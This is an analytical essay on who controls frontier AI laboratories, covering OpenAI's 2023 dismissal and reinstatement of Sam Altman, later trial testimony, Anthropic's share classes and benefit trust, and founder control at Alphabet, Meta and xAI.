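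On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the directors told Murati that they planned to dismiss Altman and make her interim chief executive. She phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, according to the technology news site GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The board told Altman at noon on Friday, Californian time, and announced its decision immediately.

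In OpenAI's announcement (2023), the directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their oversight. They gave no examples and predicted a "seamless transition". They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as president. He resigned within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

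### The search for a way out

Scott told colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman to resign too. On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea. By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to register when the state office opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to take in OpenAI's team, match their pay and replace the unvested equity they would lose. That was nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, or about $32 million for each of 770 employees, although senior researchers would have received far more than others.

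Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, joined a call in which Anthropic expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled that the other directors, especially Toner, were much more supportive. He testified almost two years later and did not know who had approached whom or what the obstacles were. Microsoft could have been one of them, because its 2019 investment had given it a veto over any merger, though not over the dismissal of a chief executive.

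By Sunday Altman was back at OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital wanted him reinstated, as did Murati. That night the directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

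### The staff letter

On Monday 20 November, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter to the board threatening to leave for Microsoft "imminently" unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. They criticised the board's conduct more than they praised Altman, and said the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. They added that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone, as quoted by Data Center Dynamics.

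Press reports give different numbers of signatories to the staff letter threatening to quit, mainly because employees kept signing all day. Tech Monitor counted 505 early on, out of a staff it put at 700, which was probably a rough estimate. Vance, Ludlow and Savov, in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*, reported about 600 of roughly 770, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* later reported more than 700. The highest count, 747 of 770 (97%) by the end of Monday, comes from unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, cited in a Financial Times report that ran as The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

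Sutskever was among the signatories. He had apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal after staff put increasing pressure on him over the weekend. He testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". After he changed his mind, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still a majority of the remaining board.

The directors did not give in at once. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that letting this happen would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that it would be consistent. On Monday night the board was still prepared to find out whether staff would really quit, The Irish Times reports. By then investors were exploring legal action, and some of OpenAI's customers were contacting its rivals Anthropic and Cohere.

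### The terms of Altman's return

On Tuesday Altman texted Microsoft's executives about who should sit on a new board. GeekWire later obtained the names from a version of the messages shown at Musk's trial. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Scott called Greene a "strong, strong no". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was "too risky". Altman said he would accept Summers to save the company and asked whether Microsoft could accept him too, and Nadella asked for Summers' phone number.

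OpenAI announced that night that under the deal Altman would return as chief executive. Brockman came back too. D'Angelo would stay on the board, joined by Summers and by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The outgoing directors won some concessions: Altman did not regain his board seat, and he had to accept an investigation of the events that led to his dismissal. Microsoft gained its observer seat, as TechCentral's *Microsoft to take non-voting position on OpenAI board* (2023) reported on 30 November.

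### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to carry out the investigation. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, but not the full report.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It concluded that the directors had removed him because they had lost trust in him, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. They had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected his removal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

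The summary establishes, about as firmly as a private review can, that the board had the legal power to remove Altman. It is weaker evidence on whether he deserved to lose his job, because two directors who gained their seats through the settlement commissioned the review, and outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached their view of his conduct. After receiving the findings, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and made him a director again.

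Sutskever's deposition supports the criticism of the board's haste. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. He admitted that he had not checked much of his memo. For example, he wrote that Altman had misled Murati about whether a new model needed a safety review. Sutskever had heard this from Murati and had not asked the colleague whose opinion was in dispute. He suggested several witnesses for the board to interview, but did not know whether anyone had interviewed them.

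### What witnesses told the court in 2026

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland at the end of April 2026. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of betraying the charitable purpose for which he had donated money, and Microsoft of helping them. The board's dismissal of Altman was relevant to Musk's case because it bore on Altman's honesty and Microsoft's influence.

Murati's recorded testimony did Altman the most damage, because she had helped to bring him back. She said he told one person one thing and another the opposite, and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Jurors also saw texts from the days after his dismissal, in which he asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction and she replied, "Sam this is very bad", Fortune (2026) reports. Altman was thus getting news from inside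 the company while the board was trying to replace him.

Toner and McCauley also testified by video. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley described herself as "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI when she joined its board in 2018. In depositions that GeekWire examined before the trial, both women said they had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from screenshots on social media. McCauley found this "extremely concerning", while Toner was used to the board knowing little. Altman replied that the board had discussed a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about this release. The directors therefore had at least one concrete example to support their complaint that he kept them uninformed, and they could have given it in November 2023.

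Nadella called the old board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a specific explanation for it. He feared that staff would leave en masse. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's xAI, or starting a new company.

Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He told the court that he returned because he cared about OpenAI's mission and people. According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned him about his conditions for returning, which included the removal of the old board and Nadella's approval of the new one.

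Most of these witnesses had something to gain from their version. Microsoft was a defendant accused of controlling OpenAI, so Nadella had reason to play down his influence, and Murati now runs a competitor. The text messages and emails from 2023 are better evidence because their authors were not writing for a court. But Musk's lawyers chose many of the documents that became public, and they were looking for signs of Microsoft's power.

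Michigan Public (2026) reports that on 18 May nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and threw out the case. Musk had sued in 2024, and International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022 for his three claims. The jurors concluded that any harm he had suffered occurred before those dates.

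The jurors therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped it to do so. Nobody had asked them whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, so the verdict vindicates neither him nor the old board. Musk promised to appeal. xAI's appeal against OpenAI is in a separate trade-secret case.

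### Leaving as a coordination problem

The board had the votes and the legal authority to remove Altman, as the law firm WilmerHale later confirmed, but it could not order anyone to work for OpenAI. An employee who resigned alone in protest would have lost a lot and changed nothing, but if 700 had resigned together, the board would have been left with few employees. Each employee therefore had to guess what the others would do.

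Suppose, using invented numbers, an employee values OpenAI as it was before the dismissal, with Altman in charge, at 10 points. If the board refuses to reinstate him and a fraction x of her colleagues leave, staying is worth 6 − 5x, because her work and shares lose value as people go. If no company will take the whole team, leaving is worth 2 however many others leave, because they scatter among employers and she loses her unvested equity. Leaving for Microsoft is worth 5 + 3x, because Microsoft replaces much of her equity and a complete team is more useful than a few engineers.

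| Colleagues who leave | Stay at OpenAI | Leave without a host | Leave for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none (x = 0) | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Half (x = 0.5) | 3.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Almost all (x = 1) | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Without Microsoft's offer, an employee does better by leaving than by staying only if 2 > 6 − 5x, where x is the share of her colleagues who leave. This means more than 80% of them must leave. With the offer, the condition becomes 5 + 3x > 6 − 5x, and the threshold falls to 12.5%. In a company of 770 people, the offer cuts the number of colleagues she must expect to leave from about 615 to about 96.

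In this example, nobody wants to leave alone even with Microsoft's offer, because staying is worth 6 and leaving only 5. The offer by itself would therefore not have caused a mass departure from OpenAI. Employees also needed to know each other's intentions, which they learned from the letter. The early count of 505 signatures was 66% of 770 employees, well above the threshold with the offer but below the threshold without it.

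Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so the directors had reason to suspect a bluff. Business Insider reported in December 2023, citing unnamed employees, that few of the staff really wanted to work for Microsoft. In the example, too, everyone would rather have Altman back at OpenAI (10 points) than move to Microsoft with the whole team (8). But even if only half of the 747 signatories had meant what they signed, about 49% of the staff would have left, and with Microsoft's offer open, the rest would have had good reason to follow. Without such an offer, departures on that scale would have fallen short of the 80% threshold, and the remaining staff would have done better to stay.

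Staff may not have known how much of their equity Microsoft would replace. If they expected less, so that leaving for Microsoft was worth only 3 + 3x, the threshold would rise to 37.5%, which the early count still exceeded. They did know that Microsoft ran OpenAI's computers and had rights to its technology, so they could expect to resume their work there, while a team that joined another company would have had to rebuild much of it.

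The offer also weakened the board's position in a way that the table does not show. Directors who put the mission above the company might accept OpenAI's collapse if it stopped or slowed work they thought was in the wrong hands, and Toner's reported remark suggests that she could imagine this. But once Microsoft was ready to hire the staff, a collapse would have moved the work to a company over which the non-profit had no authority. Even a director indifferent to OpenAI's share price could have found that worse than Altman's return.

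### Why almost everyone signed

The example shows how people with ordinary motives could end up leaving together, but not which motives they had. Some certainly acted out of loyalty to Altman. Brockman and Pachocki resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. But people could sign without trusting Altman. Murati had supplied the evidence against him and Sutskever had called him a liar in writing, yet both signed. Sutskever told the court that he had raised his concerns because he feared OpenAI could be "destroyed", according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, and by Monday the same fear was a reason to want Altman back.

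Almost everyone had a financial reason to sign. Thrive had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, nobody had yet transferred the money, and Fortune (2023) judged the sale almost certain to fall through without Altman. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team* estimated that key employees' holdings were worth $10 million or more each. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend, although he had a great deal of it. By the time of the trial, he put his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News. Testimony from one very rich founder is weak evidence of how 770 people felt. A better test would be whether employees with more to sell signed sooner, but nobody seems to have made that comparison.

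Social pressure probably explains some of the later signatures. Once 700 people had signed, colleagues could have noticed which 70 or so had not. The Financial Times reported pressure on Sutskever in particular, and Business Insider's sources said that some other employees had felt pressed to sign, but this evidence is thin. Social pressure also can't explain the first few hundred signatures, because there was little of it before many people had signed.

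The board's silence strengthened each of these motives. Staff heard no specific accusation to weigh against their loyalty or their shares. Microsoft's executives had to work out an explanation for themselves. In a Sunday morning email published by Internal Tech Emails (2026), Scott told colleagues that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman, presenting the affair as a quarrel between two people. Nadella and Shear both complained that they had no proper explanation, and WilmerHale's findings on the lack of notice and inquiry are consistent with their complaints.

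The board might not have survived even if it had explained why it removed Altman. Its case rested heavily on Murati, who was by then trying to bring Altman back, and on claims that Sutskever had not checked. The directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to outmanoeuvre them if he found out, so they started the weekend without allies among the executives, investors or staff.

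The order of events suggests that Microsoft's offer mattered a great deal. Only a handful of people are known to have resigned before Nadella announced it on Sunday night, and by the end of Monday 747 had signed a letter threatening to. However, the board also appointed Shear on Sunday night, and staff learned from this that the talks about Altman's return had failed. Either event might have prompted the letter, and the record does not show how much each contributed.

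### If Microsoft had made no offer

Employees had other options. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, promised to match the pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, according to Fortune (2023), and Mustafa Suleyman invited them to join Inflection. But Salesforce was not a frontier laboratory, Inflection was a small start-up, and neither had rights to OpenAI's models. Altman could also have founded a new company. Investors would surely have backed it, but it would have needed months to obtain chips and rebuild the work its staff had left at OpenAI.

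The most sought-after researchers would probably still have left, but over weeks and for several employers, while most of their colleagues waited. The directors would have had time to explain themselves and look for a permanent chief executive. But they would still have faced angry investors and nervous customers, and they would have depended for computing on a company they had offended. A negotiated return on terms less favourable to Altman, perhaps with more of the old directors staying on, seems more likely than an outright win for the board.

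### Whether Microsoft or the staff decided the outcome

The day after the settlement, David Meyer argued in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (2023) that it suited Microsoft very well. Altman was back and the directors most opposed to him were gone. The texts about the new board strengthen this reading. Altman asked Microsoft's executives for their approval before he agreed to terms, and neither of the candidates Nadella opposed joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined in March 2024. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his advice. The board was formally free to do so, but directors who needed Microsoft's computers would have been reluctant to ignore him.

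Yet Microsoft learned of the dismissal no more than 15 minutes in advance, and a company in control of OpenAI would have known sooner. Microsoft also did not get its way on Summers, and it received only an observer seat. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for it to join a competitor. Microsoft had reason to fear this. According to GeekWire, Nadella told the court that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" and had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams to supply OpenAI. All this fits the CMA's conclusion that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not de facto control.

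The staff made the threat that the board could not withstand, and Microsoft made it easy to carry out. Neither could have done much alone that week. Microsoft could have withheld computing or money, but that would have damaged its own products and investment. Without Microsoft, hundreds of employees would have had to give up most of their equity and trust each other to do the same. Both wanted Altman back, so the episode doesn't show which would have prevailed if they had disagreed. If Microsoft had backed the directors instead, the staff would have had to find another company with enough chips for all of them, and that company would not have had a licence to the models they had built.

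## Who formally controls each laboratory

During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. OpenAI's directors had no duty to make money for shareholders, whereas Anthropic had a more conventional board that answered to shareholders. A separate trust would gradually gain the right to choose most of the Anthropic board's members.

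Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see similar turmoil happening at Anthropic. The company has since changed its rules considerably, most of all when it listed its shares in November 2026.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, describes five classes of common stock.

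| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
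| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

General shareholder matters include shareholder proposals and electing the directors the Trust does not choose. The weight of the Class F share adjusts automatically, so Anthropic can issue any number of Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%.

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, as does Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, which has about 5% of the company. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon can't vote its large stake, but such a buyer generally could. The buyer's votes would dilute those of existing Class A shares, including the founders', but not the 50.1% of the vote that the Class F share carries.

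Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, regardless of how many shares they own. A founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep that vote, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Protos reports that Benjamin Mann, who joined in January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, has no vote there.

### How many directors the Trust elects

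Published accounts of the Trust's power differ mainly because they describe different dates. In December 2023, the Trust elected one of five directors and expected to elect three of five eventually. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust elects four of them. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) reported that on 7 October three of those four seats were held by Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, and the fourth was vacant.

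The Trust appointed Narasimhan in April 2026, which gave its directors four of the seven seats, but Jay Kreps resigned from another Trust seat in May. For at least the next four months, the board had three directors from the Trust and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had chosen. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The Trust had the right to a majority throughout but did not use it. thezvi adds that the Trust's claim to one of its seats is less straightforward than its claim to the rest, and without that seat it would have no majority.

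The Trust has five trustees when it is full. Lichtenberg names four as of October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Popular AI (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that they don't manage the company or set its strategy.

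The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei, but four of seven directors can pass an ordinary board decision, so the Trust's four directors could presumably dismiss him if they all agreed. If one refused, the trustees could replace that director and ask the board to vote again. The founders' 50.1% would not help him directly, because the Class F share has no vote on the Trust's directors.

### When founders and staff can overrule the Trust

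When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the percentage. loops did not find this override in the company's certificate of incorporation, its basic legal document, as amended in September 2026. Under the certificate, turning the Trust's share into an ordinary one required the agreement of the Trust and supermajorities of other classes. loops concluded that the override must be in the agreement that governs the Trust, which Anthropic had not made public.

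The listing created another way to overrule the Trust. thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to do so together. Employees vote on such special matters through their Class E shares, which Anthropic hands out almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity. The most influential employees are therefore likely to be those who joined early, own a lot of stock and have promised to give much of it away.

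Anthropic planned to create Class E only after completing the offering, so employees could not have used it before November 2026. Class E also expires when the Class F share does. The founders and staff can therefore overrule the Trust only by acting together, and only while founder control lasts.

### When every other shareholder votes against the founders

Suppose shareholders propose that Anthropic publish its agreement with the Trust. All seven founders oppose the proposal, and every other Class A holder supports it. The Class F share's 50.1% of the vote goes against it, which is enough to defeat it. According to Financial Express, each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, which adds about 11.2% to the opposition. The proposal loses by about 61.3% to 38.7%.

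If the founders split four to three, the majority still directs the whole Class F share. The three dissenters can vote their own shares with the public, but they still lose by 56.5% to 43.5%. Four founders who together own about 6% of Anthropic can therefore outvote everyone else, including the other three founders.

The public can win only if the founders fail to produce a majority, for example because one abstains and the other six split evenly. The Class F votes are then generally cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided enough holders take part. If 70% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, so do 70% of the Class F votes, and it passes by 70% to 30%.

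None of these votes affects the four board seats that the Trust fills.

### How founder control ends

If four founders left, the remaining three would keep control, and any two of them would form a majority that could direct 50.1% of the vote.

If a fifth founder left on 1 March 2030, two would remain. If the number stayed below three for 90 consecutive days, until 30 May 2030, a 450-day transition would begin and run until 23 August 2031. Anthropic would then take back the Class F share without paying for it. Lichtenberg mentions only the 90 days, and the longer timetable comes from Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. Founder LLC could also lose the share earlier, for example by dissolving.

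The share apparently keeps its votes during the transition. If the ordinary rules still apply, the two remaining founders would have to agree on how to cast them. If they disagreed, the share would follow the public's vote.

| Stage | Who decides general votes and fills three board seats | Who fills the other four | Who can overrule the Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the listing | Common shareholders chose two directors and preferred shareholders one | The Trust | A supermajority of shareholders, by Anthropic's 2023 account |
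| Three or more founders remain | A majority of those founders | The Trust | Founders and employees together |
| Fewer than three, for 90 and then 450 days | The remaining founders, if they agree | The Trust | Apparently still founders and employees together |
| After the Class F share ends | Class A shareholders | The Trust | The joint power ends with Class E |
| If the Class T share ends too | Class A shareholders | Presumably Class A shareholders | Nobody needs to |

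KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the Class F share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, with one group elected each year. If each group contained one of the three seats that shareholders fill, an investor who bought most of the Class A shares would need three annual elections to replace all three directors, and the Trust's four directors would still outnumber them. Even if someone with no interest in Anthropic's mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules.

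### Why Anthropic wants this, and what critics object to

Anthropic told investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times. The company wants to sell shares without letting shareholders force it to put profit first. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, it acknowledges that its structure makes an unwanted merger or takeover bid harder, and that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

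The 2026 share classes left the Trust with the same four seats but made the founders much more powerful, and investors gave up a good deal of their power. Until the listing, holders of voting preferred shares chose one director and common shareholders chose two. The founders now decide all three seats. Together with the staff, they also gained a way to bypass the Trust.

Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because the Trust elects most of its board. That status exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors, and its president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee, KSL reports. The Trust was meant to oversee management, but the exemption it creates gives a senior manager a formal role in choosing nominees.

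Critics have long doubted that the Trust could restrain the company. In 2024 the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it might be powerless, since shareholders could overrule it on terms that Anthropic kept secret. thezvi also objects to the Trust's membership, and thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, but none of the four named in October 2026 has that background.

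There is a reasonable case for some kind of override, because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody could otherwise correct them if they became incompetent or hostile to the company. OpenAI's 2023 board also chose its own members, and it nearly lost the whole staff.

But the override that Anthropic chose lets founders and staff together set the Trust aside. The Trust can therefore restrain founders whose staff disagree with them, but it is weakest when staff stand by their leaders, which is when a check is most needed. At OpenAI, 97% of employees sided with Altman within four days, though many of them knew little about the dispute. Anthropic's employees have chosen to work for founders who have stayed together since 2020, and they would probably side with them too. The trustees' best protection may be that employees would have to vote formally to disempower a body created to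 protect the public, which is more uncomfortable than signing a letter in support of a boss.

### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI was a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states could have gone to court to block its restructuring in October 2025. Kathleen Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California let it go ahead on conditions. The main conditions concern who controls the new operating company, OpenAI Group.

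1. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the Group's directors, and it can also remove them.
2. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
3. The Foundation's safety and security committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can stop the release of a model even if the company's own risk rules would allow it.
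4. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not the Group's. He can attend the Group's board meetings and see the same information as its directors.
5. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be people who did not also sit on the Group's board.
6. OpenAI must warn Delaware's attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

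Bonta also obtained a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. Anthropic was never a charity, and no public official has comparable authority over its Trust.

After the restructuring, Microsoft held 27% of the Group, the Foundation held 26%, and employees and other investors held about 47%. SoftBank said it owned about 11% at the end of 2025. These percentages shrink as OpenAI sells new shares. If it issued 15% more shares, Microsoft's stake would fall to about 23.5% (27 ÷ 1.15) and the Foundation's to about 22.6%. The Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors, and it would receive additional shares if the Group's value rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

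### Whether OpenAI's board could now remove Altman

OpenAI's board can legally remove Altman at least as easily as it could in 2023. Three of the six directors then worked for OpenAI, and the other three needed the vote of one of those employees, Sutskever, to dismiss Altman. By the end of 2025 Altman was the only executive on the board, so the outside directors could remove him without help from inside the company.

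The Foundation could also replace the Group's directors if they refused to act. This power is weaker than it seems because nearly the same people sat on both boards, and directors who had declined to dismiss Altman would be unlikely to remove themselves for that decision. Kolter and at least one other director now have to stay off the Group's board, but two people can't outvote the rest of the Foundation's board.

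Unlike the old board, OpenAI Group's directors must balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Under Delaware law, investors with at least 2% of a privately held public benefit corporation can sue if they think its directors have ignored that balance. Microsoft and SoftBank each own much more than that. Directors who halved the company's value by dismissing its chief executive would therefore face a legal risk that D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner did not.

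The exception is safety, where the directors must set shareholders' interests aside. A board that removed Altman for overriding the safety committee would be in a much stronger position than one that removed him for being hard to work with, but it would have to state that reason and show its evidence. The rule would not have helped the directors who removed him in 2023, since WilmerHale found that they had not acted out of concern about safety.

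OpenAI's staff could still threaten to leave, but no company could hire them all as cheaply as in 2023. Microsoft estimated then that doing so would cost about $25 billion, when investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion. After the restructuring, Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. If the value of the staff's unvested shares had risen in proportion, hiring everyone would have cost about $145 billion. But more laboratories now have enough chips to employ part of a team that wanted to leave.

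The directors could probably remove Altman somewhat more easily than in 2023, but they are less likely to want to. All of them except D'Angelo joined after the old board failed, and they have backed him through the restructuring and Musk's lawsuit.

### Laboratories inside larger companies

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind as an employee of Alphabet. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one. Alphabet's management can therefore replace Hassabis without consulting any trustee or foundation.

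Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can together outvote all other shareholders. Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the public buys Class A shares with one vote or Class C shares with none. Neither founder runs the company any more. If they disagreed, neither would have a majority, and other shareholders could decide the vote.

Mark Zuckerberg can control Meta without anyone else's agreement. In early 2025, he held about 61% of its votes with about 14% of its shares. If every other shareholder opposed him, he would win by almost the same margin as Anthropic's founders would. But his votes elect Meta's whole board, while Anthropic's founders fill three of seven seats and need four people to agree.

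Elon Musk has even more control. Before SpaceX absorbed xAI and listed its shares in June 2026, he held about 79% of SpaceX's votes and 42% of its equity, according to a company filing. Both events created new shares, so his exact percentages have changed, but The Straits Times says the listing concentrated power with him.

| Laboratory | Who controls the shareholder vote | Share of votes | Date | Who else can choose directors |
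|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, by majority | 50.1%, plus about 11% through their own shares | November 2026 | The Trust elects four of seven |
| OpenAI | Not decisive, since the Foundation appoints the board | – | October 2025 | – |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | About 52% | Early 2025 | Nobody |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | Early 2025 | Nobody |
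| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk | About 79% | 2025, before the merger and listing | No independent body is known |

Control of smaller laboratories can be just as concentrated. The Information reported in 2025 that Mira Murati's vote on the board of Thinking Machines Lab outweighs all the other directors' votes combined. Chinese company records from the same year showed that Liang Wenfeng held about 84% of DeepSeek.

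### Protecting a mission or escaping accountability

Founders who control the votes can choose to give up profit. Anthropic could delay a profitable model for a year, and shareholders who objected could sell their shares but not replace the founders. Without that control, an activist investor might buy a few percent of the company, win over the big pension funds and demand a faster release. Anyone who thinks commercial pressure is the main danger in AI has a good reason to prefer founder control.

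Investors don't seem to suffer much on average when founders keep control through a separate class of shares. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control caused the better returns, because founders of the most promising companies can demand control when investors are eager to buy. Three years is also a short time, and stock returns don't measure whether a company kept to a mission.

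The same power also protects founders when their critics are right. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had tried for years to raise them at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg's votes also let him keep funding virtual reality through more than $60 billion of losses, and nobody could have stopped him. That decision may yet prove right.

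Founder control protects a laboratory's mission from outsiders but not from the founders. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported the following year, even though Musk still controlled the company. Unless someone else can enforce a founder's promise, it depends on the founder's willingness to keep it. By that standard, OpenAI has the best formal arrangement of the five, because the Foundation and two attorneys general can all act against the management. Anthropic comes next because its Trust has real power, although the founders and staff can overrule it if they agree to do so. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no similar arrangement.

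Anthropic's shareholders have one legal remedy. In a listed public benefit corporation, investors who together hold $2 million of shares can sue the directors for failing to balance profit with the public purpose. At Anthropic's size, that is a tiny stake. Users of Claude, and everyone else the company says it exists to benefit, can't bring such a case. Courts also tend to defer to directors who have considered that balance and have no conflict of interest.

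In 2017 the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued that founder control becomes harder to justify over time. A founder's skills may go out of date, and as he sells his shares he bears less of the losses from his mistakes. Anthropic's rule partly addresses this by ending the founders' control when they leave, but long tenure or poor judgment does not end it, and none of them needs to retire soon. thezvi expects their control to last until well after Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world.

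The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If it goes to people outside the group, their joint stake will fall from about 10% of the company to about 2%. Their share of the general vote will fall only from about 61% to about 52%, because the Class F share will still carry 50.1%. The smaller stake would give them less financial reason both to put profit ahead of safety and to run the company well.

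## What happened to laboratories after their leaders left

Founders with enough votes to prevent shareholders from removing them can still resign. Since 2020, founders or senior researchers have left OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Alibaba, and two start-ups founded by former OpenAI executives. Each departure raises the questions of where those who left went, who paid for the move, and how the laboratory's models, staff and valuation fared afterwards.

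### The group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic

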